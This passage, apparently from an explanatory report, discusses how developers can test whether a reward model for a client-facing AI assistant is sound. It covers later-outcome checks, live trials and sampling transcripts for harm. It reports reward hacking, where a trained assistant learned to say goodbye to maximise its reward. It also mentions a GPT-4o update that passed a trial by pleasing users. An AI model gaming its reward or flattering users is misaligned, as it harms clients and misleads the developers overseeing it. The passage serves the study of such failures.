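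The developer can also compare the reward with a later outcome that wasn't used in training, such as whether clients returned the medicine or soon had to see a doctor. If conversations with high rewards turn out no better, the reward is probably useless. Better outcomes don't prove that the reward is sound, because easy clients may lead to both high rewards and good outcomes. The reward may also stop predicting the outcome once a policy is trained to maximise it. Han and colleagues' reward model predicted the change in hearts across ten earlier versions of the assistant with a correlation of 0.95, but none of those versions had been trained on it. The version that was trained on it learned to say goodbye. The correlation is also uncertain because it is based on only ten versions, and its 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99.

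A live trial is the most convincing test, but it is also the most expensive and puts real clients at risk if the reward is wrong. The GPT-4o update passed a live trial, partly because the trial measured whether users liked the model. A trial should therefore measure something closer to the expert's aim than the reward does, and last long enough for harm to appear.

The average outcome can still improve when a few people are harmed. If 98 per cent of clients gain one point and 2 per cent lose 20, the average rises by 0.58 points. Experts should also read transcripts, but a random sample of 100 would have a 13 per cent chance of including no harmed clients. It would be better to choose some from the clients who are easiest to influence, such as those who seem to depend heavily on the service.
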